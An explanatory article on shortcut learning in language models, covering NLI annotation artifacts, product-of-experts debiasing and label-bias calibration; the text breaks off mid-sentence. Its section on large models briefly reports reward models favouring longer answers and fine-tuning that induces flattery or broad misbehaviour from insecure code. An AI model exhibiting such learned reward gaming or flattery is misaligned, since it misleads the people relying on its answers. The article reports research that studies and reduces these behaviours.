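# Calibration and product-of-experts ideas for reducing shortcuts in large language models without fine-tuning

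## What are shortcuts, and why seek a remedy that leaves the model's weights alone?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the words that could come next in a text. With a suitable prompt, it can sort reviews, grade answers or judge whether one sentence follows from another. It often reaches the right answer through a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in familiar data but not when conditions change. Most methods for reducing shortcuts change how the model is trained. In one of them, product of experts, the model trains alongside a second model that relies only on the shortcut. A newer group of methods, called calibration, leaves the finished model as it is and corrects the probabilities it gives to each label. A survey from 2024 suggested that product of experts and calibration are related, so an idea developed for training might also work on a model nobody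 can retrain.

### A word that gives the answer away

The standard example of a shortcut comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For the big NLI datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers were given a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, the contradiction is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Adding "not" is a quick way to contradict a premise, and many workers did it. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" had become strong signs of contradiction. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, reports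 that "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in SNLI's training data, always with the label contradiction.

No individual item here is wrong, but the sample as a whole rewards the rule "a negation word means contradiction". To test how well such rules work, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI right, while always giving the most common label would get roughly 35%. The best of three NLI models of the time scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the items this classifier had solved, and 72.7% on the rest.

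Ordinary testing averages over the two groups and hides the gap. The test items come from the same workers with the same habits as the training items, so a model that has learned the habit does well on both. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake-news and sarcasm detection, makes the same point about the common practice of holding back a fifth of a dataset for testing. To expose the shortcut, somebody has to break the pattern on purpose. Román Jaimes kept each hypothesis, telltale words included, and had a language model rewrite the premise so that the label changed. A small fine-tuned model with 89.4% accuracy on ordinary SNLI got both members of such a pair right only 63.5% of the time. (A model that ignored the premise would get no pair right, since it must give the same answer twice.)

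Large prompted models show the problem too, though its severity depends on the year. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) appended true but irrelevant clauses such as "and green is not red" to the hypotheses, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. Negation probably doesn't account for the whole drop, because accuracy still fell to 67.4% when they scattered phrases without a negation word, such as "red is red", through the items.

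Newer models do much better. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested eight large models on new items built from Wikipedia text published after 1 September 2026. The models scored 93–98% on items without the best-known cues, so they can do the inference. But with all nouns removed, every model kept more of its above-chance accuracy on items in MultiNLI's style (50–75%) than on items without the cues (37–57%). When only nouns and verbs remained, which also removed "not" and "never", the order reversed in all seven models tested this way. The items were easy and most had a single human annotator, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Still, current models seem to fall back on the cues when the text contains little other useful information, rather than depending on them.

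### Label probabilities and logits

Fine-tuning trains a model further for a task, usually on labeled examples, and changes its weights. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged: the user puts instructions into the prompt, perhaps with a few demonstrations (example inputs with their labels). Prompting does not by itself prevent a model from using shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a comparison in which prompted GPT-3 mostly beat smaller fine-tuned models on tests that break the usual patterns. GPT-3 still did much better on items where the shortcut led to the right answer than on items where it led to the wrong one.

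To classify with a prompted model, one can read off the probability of each label word as a continuation of the prompt. If a label y consists of several tokens (words or pieces of words), their probabilities multiply. For a prompt P and an input x,

p(y | P, x) = p(y₁ | P, x) × p(y₂ | P, x, y₁) × …

Rescaling these values so that they sum to one over the permitted labels gives the label probabilities.

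A logit is a score before it is converted to a probability. With two labels, it is the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which gives a logit of about 1.39. Logits are useful because multiplying odds corresponds to adding logits, so a bias can be added or subtracted.

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, write a shortcut in exactly this form. Take a yes/no label and a shortcut feature with value s. Assume that the model has learned the probabilities of its training data perfectly, and that within each label the feature is independent of the relevant content. Then

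model's logit = logit from the relevant content + λ(s), where λ(s) = log [P(s | yes) / P(s | no)].

Suppose the feature appears in 95% of the "no" texts and 5% of the "yes" texts. Then λ(s) is about −2.94. If a text has the feature and its content alone would give "yes" a probability of 80%, the log-odds of "yes" are 1.39 − 2.94 = −1.55, a probability of about 17%. While the association holds, 17% is the correct probability, and a model that ignored the feature would do worse. The 17% becomes wrong when the association no longer holds. The term to remove is λ(s), which varies across inputs with the feature.

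### Two meanings of "calibration"

In the older sense, a model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 70% probability, about 70% are right. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use this sense in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, where they report that adding demonstrations first worsens calibration and later improves it. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

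In work on prompting, "calibration" often means estimating which labels the prompt favours and adjusting the label probabilities to compensate. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) proposes one such method. It targets label bias, a preference for some labels regardless of the input. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) places these corrections within the literature on confidence. This is understandable, since one of them borrows its formula from an older confidence method, but it makes the corrections easy to confuse with confidence calibration.

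A model can be calibrated in one sense and not the other. One that gives each NLI label a probability of one third on a balanced dataset has perfect confidence calibration but is useless. Conversely, a correction can make a model rank the right label first more often while its stated probabilities stay wrong. *TriCalRAG* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing faults in computer systems, distinguishes the two senses. It tests two label-bias corrections and warns that its own measure, the share of positive predictions, does not measure probabilistic calibration.

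The older sense of calibration matters for shortcuts in one place, product-of-experts training, which relies on a bias expert, a model that predicts the label from the shortcut alone. In experiments covering this family of methods, *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (2021) found that debiasing worked less well the further the bias expert's confidence was from its accuracy. This makes sense, because a bias expert that overstates the shortcut's strength can lead to too large a correction.

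### Instinctive and acquired shortcuts

A prompted model can get a shortcut from its training or from the prompt. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls shortcuts from training instinctive. Its examples include giving higher probability to label words that are common in ordinary text, and favouring the first or last option in a multiple-choice list. A model may also answer that Bill Gates is the founder of Microsoft when the passage says only that he visited one of its buildings. Acquired shortcuts come from the demonstrations in the prompt. If every demonstration that mentions flowers has the label "positive", the model may label the next text that mentions flowers positive too, even if the text is gloomy.

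The distinction between instinctive and acquired shortcuts is not always clear. Song and colleagues list negation words under acquired shortcuts and cite the tests by Yuan and colleagues there. But GPT-4's fall to 54.3% happened with no demonstrations in the prompt, which makes the shortcut instinctive by Song and colleagues' own definition. The same word can presumably be either kind of shortcut, depending on where the model learned the association. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that instinctive shortcuts may help a model learn acquired ones.

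### The suggested link

The idea that calibration and product of experts are related comes from the same survey. Song and colleagues observe that researchers usually remove shortcuts from small models during fine-tuning, while for large models they mostly intervene during inference. They call calibration methods "similar to Product-of-Experts to some extent" because both adjust the prediction probabilities. They suggest that such connections may guide the transfer of methods from one setting to the other, but give no derivation or test.

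Calibration and product of experts both adjust the probabilities, but that is a rather weak reason to group them. Temperature scaling, a standard fix for overconfidence, also adjusts probabilities, by dividing every logit by the same number. This never changes which label ranks highest, so it cannot stop a shortcut from deciding the answer. The two methods also differ in timing, since product of experts changes what the main model learns, while calibration is applied after training.

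Du and colleagues do report a finding that makes a transfer more plausible. In one analysis, debiased models encoded more bias in their internal representations than they had before debiasing. This led to speculation that their better results came from the final layer, which turns representations into labels. If so, some of the benefit of debiasing in training came from a correction close to the output, where a test-time method can also act. But this explanation is speculative and concerns small fine-tuned models.

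### Why not retrain?

Matton and colleagues argue on practical grounds for a remedy at test time, when the model is being used. Removing a shortcut by training takes labelled data, access to the weights and a lot of computing power, and users often have none of these. Song and colleagues add the risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities while learning new ones. Román Jaimes's experiment shows a mild case. Fine-tuning only on the rewritten pairs raised the share of pairs with both answers right from 63.5% to 81.0%, but accuracy on ordinary SNLI dropped from 89.4% to 84.1%. Mixing in a fresh sample of the original data at each pass cut the loss to one point. Forgetting is therefore avoidable, at least in a small model, but avoiding it this way requires the original training data, which customers of a commercial model do not have.

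Access to fine-tuning is also shrinking. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI stopped letting organizations that had never fine-tuned a model start, and in July it extended the restriction to those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model. Active customers can start new training jobs only until January 6, 2027, according to a company notice quoted in the developer-forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Anyone with the hardware and labelled examples can still fine-tune open-weight models.

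Calibration requires much less data and computation than fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues say their method needs no labelled examples, runs only at inference, and adds negligible overhead. *Language Models in the Loop* (2022) uses this type of correction because popular methods for fixing confidence need labelled data.

These corrections leave the weights alone but still need label probabilities, which some providers do not return. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could get answer scores from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro but not from Mistral Large 3 or Grok 4.7. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer gives the error message to expect from OpenAI's GPT-5 series: reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (2026) raises the same objection to several other inference-time methods.

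### What a successful transfer would have to show

Du and colleagues say that any such remedy should improve accuracy when conditions change, without giving up good accuracy on familiar data. A higher score on an ordinary benchmark does not establish this, because the correction may have fixed something else. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the nouns from MultiNLI items, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of them. Correcting this label bias by subtracting each answer's average score raised the share of above-chance performance that the model kept from 22% to 49%. But another model, OLMo 3 32B, still showed a shortcut pattern after the same correction, as items solvable from the hypothesis alone lost 7.5 points less than the others.

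A more telling test is a reversed test set, in which the shortcut points to the opposite label from the one it pointed to in training. Matton and colleagues fine-tuned models on data where one value of the shortcut appeared in 95% of the examples with one label and 5% of those with the other, then swapped the percentages for testing. A model that relies heavily on the shortcut does worse than guessing on the reversed set. Matton and colleagues report ECE separately from AUROC, which is the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. They do so because a remedy can rank the texts correctly and still assign them the wrong probabilities.

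Even a reversed test set can mislead if a correction overshoots, so that "not" now counts as evidence against contradiction. Such a correction would score very well on reversed data and badly on the original kind. A good correction must therefore improve results on reversed data with little or no loss on original data. Pairs like Román Jaimes's are harder for an overshooting correction to do well on, because both items contain the same negation word but have different right answers.

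## How does product-of-experts training stop a model from learning a known shortcut?

In product-of-experts training, the developer uses a second model, the bias expert, to capture the shortcut, and trains the main model in combination with it. The main model then gains little by learning what the bias expert already predicts. After training, the developer discards the bias expert and uses only the main model. Two groups published this method for language tasks at about the same time. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, tested it on five kinds of data, and He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, derived the same formula differently. Both versions need someone who knows what the shortcut is and can model it.

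### Training in pairs

Take NLI, with "a negation word means contradiction" as the shortcut. A suitable bias expert could be a classifier that sees the hypothesis but never the premise. Clark and colleagues train the bias expert first, on the same data that the main model will use, and then freeze it, so that its weights no longer change. For every training example, both models now give a probability to each label. If m(y) is the main model's probability for label y and b(y) is the bias expert's, their product is

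q(y) = m(y) × b(y) / Σₖ m(k) × b(k)

where the sum runs over all labels k and makes the results add up to one. The loss for the example is −log q(correct label). This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, except that ordinary training would use m(correct label). Only the main model's weights change in response. At test time the main model answers with m(y), and nothing takes the place of the missing factor b(y).

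Any predictor can serve as the bias expert. Clark et al. use a linear classifier over word-overlap features for one task. For questions about images, they use a model given only the first few words of the question. In the version that He et al. call residual fitting, the main model learns what to add to the bias expert's logits to reach the right answer. For classification with cross-entropy, this is the same as multiplying the two models' probabilities.

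### Why solved examples have little effect

The gradient of the loss measures how strongly an example pushes on each of the main model's logits. Let z(k) be the main model's logit for label k. Because m(k) is proportional to e^z(k), the loss is

−z(correct) − log b(correct) + log Σₖ b(k) e^z(k)

The derivative of the loss with respect to the main model's logit for label k is q(k) − 1 if k is the correct label and q(k) otherwise, where q is the product's probability. Training therefore raises the correct label's logit with a gradient of size 1 − q(correct), whereas ordinary training uses 1 − m(correct), where m is the main model's own probability. If the main model is undecided between two labels, the gradient in ordinary training has size 0.5. With the product, it shrinks to 0.05 when the bias expert gives the correct label 95%, because the product also gives it 95%, and grows to 0.95 when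 the bias expert gives it only 5%.

Suppose 95 of 100 hypotheses containing "not" are contradictions. In ordinary training with an undecided model, the 95 push toward contradiction with a total force of 47.5 and the other 5 push back with 2.5, so the model quickly learns that "not" means contradiction. With a bias expert that gives contradiction a 95% probability, the 95 examples push with 95 × 0.05 = 4.75 and the 5 exceptions push back with 5 × 0.95 = 4.75. These forces cancel, so the word "not" by itself no longer moves the main model in either direction. The balance depends on the bias expert's confidence being accurate, since at 99% the exceptions would push harder. Anything that distinguishes the exceptions from the rest, such as how the premise relates to the hypothesis, still moves the main model.

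He and colleagues show that a bias expert that gives every label the same probability leaves ordinary training unchanged. When the bias expert is certain and right about an example, the gradient is zero, so the main model learns nothing from that example. If the shortcut reveals the label in every training example, the main model therefore learns nothing. Ordinary training does no better on such data, because nothing in the data separates the shortcut from the real task. He and colleagues conclude that the data need additions from outside.

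Short of that extreme, the method worked well in their controlled test. They put a word naming a label in front of each SNLI hypothesis, varied how often it named the correct label in the training data, and made it random in the test data. At a rate of 90%, ordinary models lost about 20 points of accuracy, while the debiased models never lost more than about 5. They also tried the cruder remedy of deleting every training example that the bias expert gets right. With a bias expert built from handcrafted features, BERT, a small language model from 2018, then scored 46.3% on ordinary SNLI, compared with 86.5% after residual fitting with the same bias expert and 90.8% after ordinary training. The small updates that residual fitting still makes on examples the bias expert gets right therefore seem to matter a good deal.

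### The justification from Bayes' rule

Clark and colleagues justify the multiplication with a short derivation. Divide an input x into the shortcut and the signal, meaning everything else in the input. Bayes' rule gives

p(y | x) ∝ p(y | signal) × p(shortcut | y, signal)

where ∝ means "proportional to, across the labels". Next comes the assumption that the signal and the shortcut are independent given the label. Among contradictions, for example, the presence of "not" must carry no information about the rest of the text. Then p(shortcut | y, signal) is simply p(shortcut | y), and a second use of Bayes' rule turns this into p(y | shortcut) / p(y), up to a factor that is the same for all labels. The result is

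p(y | x) ∝ p(y | signal) × p(y | shortcut) / p(y)

The bias expert supplies p(y | shortcut). For the product to match p(y | x), the main model has to supply the remaining factor, which no longer contains the shortcut. For two equally common labels, this is again Matton and colleagues' formula, in which the bias expert's logit is λ(s) and the main model learns the logit from the relevant content.

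Dividing by p(y) keeps the base rate of each label from being counted twice. If 80% of all answers are "yes" and an input contains no other clue, each factor gives "yes" odds of 4 to 1, and their product gives odds of 16 to 1. Clark and colleagues leave p(y) out. This makes no difference in MultiNLI, where the labels are equally common. In their image task, they wanted to remove the main model's bias toward common answers, and leaving out the division does this because the main model then learns p(y | signal) / p(y).

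The weak point of this method is its assumption that the shortcut is independent of the rest of the input given the label. A crowd worker who negates a premise probably keeps most of its other words, so "not" and high word overlap would tend to occur together among contradictions. The product can still fit the training data in this case. With enough data, the best main model is proportional to p(y | x) / b(y) whether or not the assumption holds (and the same division could be done at test time). But this quotient is free of the shortcut only under independence. Otherwise the main model has to correct the bias expert's errors, and it keeps making those corrections after the bias expert is removed.

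### When the shortcut is reliable only in some places

To provoke this failure, Clark and colleagues placed a "0", "1" or "2" in front of each MultiNLI hypothesis as an artificial shortcut. In 80% of the training examples, this first token matched the label nine times out of ten, and the hypothesis ended in a "0". In the other 20%, the first token was random and the hypothesis ended in a "1". The bias expert saw only the first token, so it could not detect when that token was random, but the main model could.

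Over the whole training set, the first token indicates the right label about 79% of the time, so a well-trained bias expert assigns that label a probability of about 79%. When the input ends in "1", the first token is right only one time in three. To bring the product down to one in three, the main model must offset the bias expert by assigning the indicated label only about 6%, if the text offers no other clue. Clark and colleagues observed a milder form of this. On such inputs, their main model assigned the indicated label 22.5% on average, compared with 33% for a neutral model.

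Accuracy on test data with random tokens was 63.23% without debiasing and 71.85% with the plain product. A model trained only on data with random tokens reached 78.86%. The gap was much smaller in a simpler version, where the first token matched the label 80% of the time regardless of the rest of the input. There, the plain product reached 76.27% and the model trained with random tokens reached 78.94%.

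Their remedy, the learned-mixin, lets the main model decide for each input how far to trust the bias expert:

q(y) ∝ m(y) × b(y)^g(x), with g(x) = log(1 + e^(w·h(x)))

h(x) is the main model's last internal representation of the input, and w is a list of weights learned along with the rest. The form of g keeps it positive, so the main model cannot reverse the bias expert's prediction. Setting g to 1 gives the plain product, and setting it to 0 switches the bias expert off. In the test above, g was nearly 0 when the first token was random and averaged about 1.9 otherwise. The main model gave the indicated label 34.5%, close to neutral, and its accuracy rose to 75.75%.

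The main model can still learn the shortcut itself if it switches the bias expert off by setting g to nearly zero everywhere, and the loss does not prevent this. Clark and colleagues saw this on Adversarial SQuAD, a reading test in which each passage contains an extra sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it. The average g was 0.13, and the learned-mixin had an F1 score (the overlap between the predicted and correct answers) of 42.25, no better than the 42.54 of a model without debiasing. To fix this, they added a penalty proportional to the entropy of the bias expert's contribution, which is b(y)^g(x) rescaled to sum to one. Entropy is highest when all labels are equally likely, as they are in this contribution when g is zero, so the penalty pushes g away from zero. The average g rose to 5.16 and the F1 score to 51.84, but the score on ordinary SQuAD fell from 80.61 to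 75.94.

The variants differ most on the image task, where the usual answer to "What sport…" is "tennis" in the training data but "skiing" in the test data. The plain product raised accuracy only from 39.18% to 39.93%. The learned-mixin reached 48.69%, and adding the penalty brought it to 52.05%.

The results with the penalty are weaker evidence because Clark and colleagues chose its weight on the test data. They acknowledge this, and explain that they had no other data in which the shortcut failed. The weights range from 0.005 in the artificial test to 2.0 on Adversarial SQuAD, so a developer who cannot see in advance how the shortcut will fail would have a hard time guessing the right value. The plain product and the learned-mixin without the penalty have no such setting.

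### Word overlap and the HANS test

The best-known test of these methods is HANS, a dataset designed to defeat a different NLI shortcut, word overlap. In MultiNLI, a hypothesis that shares most of its words with the premise usually follows from it. In HANS, every hypothesis consists entirely of words from the premise, but only half of the hypotheses follow from it. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor." Clark and colleagues gave their bias expert five measures of word overlap and used it to train BERT on MultiNLI. They compared the product with reweighting, which weights each training example by 1 − b(correct label) instead of multiplying probabilities.

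| Training of BERT (accuracy, %) | MultiNLI | HANS | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.24 | 62.40 | 98.4 | 26.4 |
| Reweighting | 83.54 | 69.19 | 77.7 | 60.6 |
| Product of experts | 82.97 | 67.92 | 64.7 | 71.2 |
| Learned-mixin | 84.29 | 64.00 | 98.1 | 29.9 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 83.97 | 66.15 | 96.1 | 36.2 |

The product of experts gains 5.5 points on HANS and loses 1.3 on MultiNLI, but simple reweighting does better on both. Clark and colleagues noticed that scores varied a lot between runs and suspect that the product adds to the instability. Reweighting did worse in another artificial test, where the first token matched the label only 3% of the time and so ruled one label out. The bias expert then gave the correct label a probability of about 50% in almost every example, which made all the weights nearly equal. Reweighting reached only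 70.36%, compared with 77.33% for the product.

The product's gain on HANS comes from pairs without entailment, where accuracy rises by 45 points. Accuracy on pairs with entailment falls by 34. Both figures are from the last two columns of the table, which average over the three kinds of sentence pair in HANS. A model that had only become more reluctant to answer "entailment" would show a similar pattern, so we can't tell from accuracy alone whether BERT also got better at telling the two kinds apart. AUROC could show this, because a general reluctance would not change it, but Clark and colleagues do not report it.

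Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* and confirmed the gain on HANS, from 63.8% to 71.0%. This time the product did better than reweighting, which reached 69.2%. But the model debiased against word overlap did worse on several tests of other shortcuts, falling from 73.9% to 70.1% on a test made up of items whose surface patterns point to the wrong label. Multiplying in three bias experts at once, for word overlap, hypothesis-only cues and sentence length, gave 61.5% on HANS, below the model without any debiasing. Training three separate models by reweighting and combining their predictions gave 72.5%.

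The evidence that product-of-experts training stops a model from learning the negation shortcut is weak. Liu and colleagues also trained with a bias expert that saw only the hypothesis, the natural choice for countering telltale words. On the two test sets aimed at such words, product-of-experts training scored slightly below ordinary training (71.8% against 72.2%, and 73.0% against 73.9%). In tests by He and colleagues, BERT was given items with an irrelevant phrase such as "false is not true" attached, much like the clauses that Yuan and colleagues later used on GPT-4. Ordinary BERT had an F1 score of 2.4 for entailment on these items. The debiased versions scored between 4.3 and 17.9, so they still failed nearly all the time. He and colleagues suggest that the attached phrases also confuse the model in other ways, which fits the GPT-4 results.

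### Weak models as bias experts for unknown shortcuts

Building a bias expert by hand takes knowledge that developers often lack. Two groups instead used a model too limited to learn much besides shortcuts. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, trained a copy of the main model for several epochs on a small random sample of the data. They had seen that BERT learns an artificial shortcut within the first few thousand training steps, well before it learns the task. Product-of-experts training with this bias expert reached 68.5% on HANS, against 67.9% with the handmade one, but accuracy on MultiNLI dropped from 84.5% to 80.7%. To recover some of this accuracy, they gradually flattened the bias expert's probabilities toward the end of training, so that the main model could also learn from the easy examples. This raised MultiNLI accuracy to 81.9%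 and lowered HANS accuracy to 66.8%.

In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) instead limited the size of the bias expert, to 4 million parameters against BERT's 110 million. This small model learned both known shortcuts without being told about them. The researchers inspected 1,000 training examples on which it was confident and wrong. In 43% of them it had predicted contradiction and the hypothesis contained a negation, and in another 43% it had predicted entailment and the premise and hypothesis shared many words.

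The size of the bias expert matters a great deal. Sanh and colleagues also tried one with 41 million parameters. The main model then got 97% of the HANS pairs without entailment right, but only 3% of the pairs with entailment and 28% of MultiNLI, less than guessing would give. A bias expert that large had learned much of the task itself, so the correction overshot and the main model learned to avoid correct answers along with the shortcut.

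Later work refined the bias expert. In *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained one yes/no classifier per label, because competition between the labels slowed the learning of shortcuts. Their main model reached 72.6% on HANS and 82.7% on MultiNLI. It was still 93.5% accurate on the entailment pairs, so much less of this gain comes from a general tendency to avoid answering "entailment". *DBR* (2025) gives its bias expert only the top shortcut words of each text, and uses the result to regularize the main model's training rather than combining the two models in a product.

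### A 2026 study of SNLI

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) is the most recent NLI study to use the name. Mathew trained ELECTRA-small, a model with 14 million parameters, on all of SNLI. The bias expert was a model of the same design that saw only the hypothesis. Accuracy was 89.30% with ordinary training and 89.10% with product-of-experts training. The share of test items on which the main model and the bias expert gave the same label fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. On 150 test items with a negation word and high word overlap, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, a difference of about six items.

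Despite its title, the study reweights training examples rather than multiplying probabilities. Each example's weight is 1 / (c^1.5 + ε), where c is the bias expert's highest probability for any label and ε is a small constant. Clark and colleagues instead used the probability of the correct label, so an example that the bias expert gets confidently wrong keeps nearly its full weight. Under Mathew's formula, such an example counts as little as one that the bias expert gets confidently right, even though in a product of experts these are the examples that train the model against the shortcut.

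Mathew also gives inconsistent figures for the bias expert's accuracy, with 57.7% in the text and 45.80% in the results table. The higher figure cannot come from the same test, because a model that is right on 89.1% of the items and a bias expert that is right on 57.7% must agree on at least 46.8% of them, and the reported agreement is 45.00%. Mathew labels the comparison of different exponents as simulated, so it is not evidence that 1.5 is the best choice. The study suggests that mild reweighting does little harm to accuracy on familiar data, but it has no reversed test set and does not test the product of experts itself.

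### Uses on large language models

Applications of the original recipe to large language models seem to be rare. The clearest example involves reward models, which predict how much people would like a chatbot's answers and whose scores guide its further training. Reward models tend to learn that longer answers are better. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model in a product of experts with a 560-million-parameter bias expert. They added random noise to the bias expert's input to obscure the meaning of the words, expecting that length would still be detectable. They trained the two models together, without freezing either, and then used only the large one to supply rewards. Its rewards were spread more evenly across short and long answers than those of an ordinary reward model. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward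 Model in RLHF* (2025) also uses a separate model of length, but instead of combining the two models in a product, it trains the reward model to be uncorrelated with the length model's predictions.

In 2026 the multiplication itself returned in a more general form. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from a known result about training a language model on rewards while a penalty keeps it close to its starting point. The best possible outcome is

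new model(answer) ∝ old model(answer) × c₁^(1/β) × c₂^(1/β) × …

where each c measures how strongly the answer expresses one rewarded property, such as helpfulness or flattery, and β is the strength of the penalty. The separation into factors assumes that the properties are statistically independent, which recalls the assumption of Clark and colleagues. If flattery is unwanted, something other than the model's weights has to account for that factor during training. One can subtract it from the reward, shift the model's internal activations toward flattery while it trains, or ask for flattery in the training prompt. The model then learns only the remaining factors, just as the main model learns only what the bias expert leaves over.

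Bhalla and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B. They altered 5% of its training data to teach unwanted traits such as overconfidence and forced cheerfulness, then tried to keep the model from acquiring them. All three interventions substantially reduced the traits. Deleting the tokens that expressed a trait was less reliable when the trait was spread thinly over a whole answer.

Inoculation prompting means asking for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to judge sentiment on data with a built-in shortcut, using a prompt that told the model to rely on it. On test data that reversed the shortcut, the best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Prompts that named the wrong shortcut did much worse, so the effect depends on the prompt supplying the right pattern. A separate paper with the same title,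 *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), offers a matching explanation, which is that training puts less pressure on the model to learn a behaviour the prompt already brings out. It also warns that later prompts may trigger the behaviour again. A discarded bias expert doesn't pose this risk, because it was never part of the main model.

Other recent methods for large models do not use a bias expert. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) filters the gradient so that fine-tuning does not build new reliance on an unwanted factor. In a coding model with 32 billion parameters, this removed the broad misbehaviour caused by training on insecure code and kept 98% of the fine-tuned model's performance on the task. *Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) removes part of the weight change after fine-tuning, without data or retraining. It has the same limit that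 He and colleagues described for the product of experts. When a planted marker revealed the label in every training example, the weight change contained only the shortcut, and the only remedy was to move the weights back toward those of the original model.

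## How does calibration correct a prompted model's label probabilities?

Calibration estimates how strongly a prompt favours each label regardless of the input, then divides the model's label probabilities by that estimate. The best-known methods all use this division and differ mainly in how they obtain the estimate. They target label bias, which is simpler than a shortcut because it shifts predictions in the same direction for every input.

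### Contextual calibration

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found that GPT-3's accuracy depended heavily on details of the prompt that should not matter. In classifying film reviews, reordering four demonstrations could move the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter version from 54.3% to 93.4%. They traced this to three label biases. The model favoured labels that were frequent among the demonstrations, labels near the end of the prompt, and label words common in ordinary text. When the demonstrations were three positive reviews followed by a negative one, it called nearly 90% of new reviews negative.

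Together these biases mostly shift all the probabilities in one direction. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave so many reviews a high probability of being positive that the best cutoff was 68% instead of 50%. At that cutoff it was 94% accurate. Finding the right cutoff normally takes labelled examples, and contextual calibration estimates it without them:

1. Keep the whole prompt, demonstrations included, and put a content-free input such as "N/A" where the review would go.
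2. Read off the label probabilities. "N/A" is neither positive nor negative, so any departure from an even split counts as bias.
3. For each real input, divide each label's probability by its content-free probability and rescale the results to sum to one.

For a prompt P, an input x and labels k, this gives

q(y | x) = [p(y | P, x) / p(y | P, "N/A")] / Σₖ [p(k | P, x) / p(k | P, "N/A")]

Suppose a model gives "positive" 70% and "negative" 30% when the input is "N/A", and 60% and 40% when the input is a real review. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.6 / 0.7 ≈ 0.857 and 0.4 / 0.3 ≈ 1.333, which rescale to about 39% and 61%. The answer changes to "negative" because the model gave "positive" a lower probability for the review than for "N/A". In logits, the same correction is the subtraction 0.41 − 0.85 = −0.44.

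With two labels, the correction just moves the cutoff from 50% to 70%. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that several later methods are also equivalent to a cutoff on the model's log-odds and differ only in where they set it. When the cutoff is the same for every input, the correction cannot change which of two texts the model ranks as more positive, so AUROC does not change.

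The published formula differs from step 3 in that it puts the ratios through a softmax, which exponentiates them before rescaling. This changes the probabilities but not which label ranks first. For example, if there are two labels and the content-free input gives them equal probability, the softmax version can never give a label more than about 88%, even if the model originally gave it 100%. Its output can therefore be used to choose a label, but it is a poor measure of confidence.

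Zhao and colleagues tested calibration on GPT-3 with up to eight demonstrations, using five random sets of demonstrations and averaging over three content-free inputs. The largest gain was on DBPedia, a task of sorting texts into 14 topics. The 175-billion-parameter version rose from 22.0% to 59.7% there without demonstrations. The 2.7-billion-parameter version rose from 59.1% to 79.9% on film reviews with four demonstrations. Calibration made little difference where the large model already did well. Its accuracy on film reviews with eight demonstrations went from 95.6% to 95.3%. On RTE, an NLI test with two labels, the large model never gained more than 1.7 points. These results are dated, since GPT-3 is from 2020.

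### Other things to divide by

Later methods kept the division and looked for a better divisor.

| Method | Divides each label's probability by | Bias it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | its probability for "N/A" or a similar input | labels favoured by the prompt or common in ordinary text |
| Domain-conditional PMI | its probability after a short phrase typical of the task | answers with common or rare wording |
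| Domain-context calibration | its average probability for random words from the task's texts | the same as contextual calibration, plus labels that the task's vocabulary suggests |
| Batch calibration | its typical probability over a batch of real inputs | any preference that runs through the batch |
| PriDe | the preference for its option letter, found by rotating the options | preference for "A", "B" and so on |

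Domain-conditional PMI is for multiple-choice questions whose answers are free text. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water and can choose a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup or a puddle. A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, so "bathtub" takes a large share although it is not an option, and the rare phrase "whirlpool bath" is left with little. The remedy is to score each answer y by

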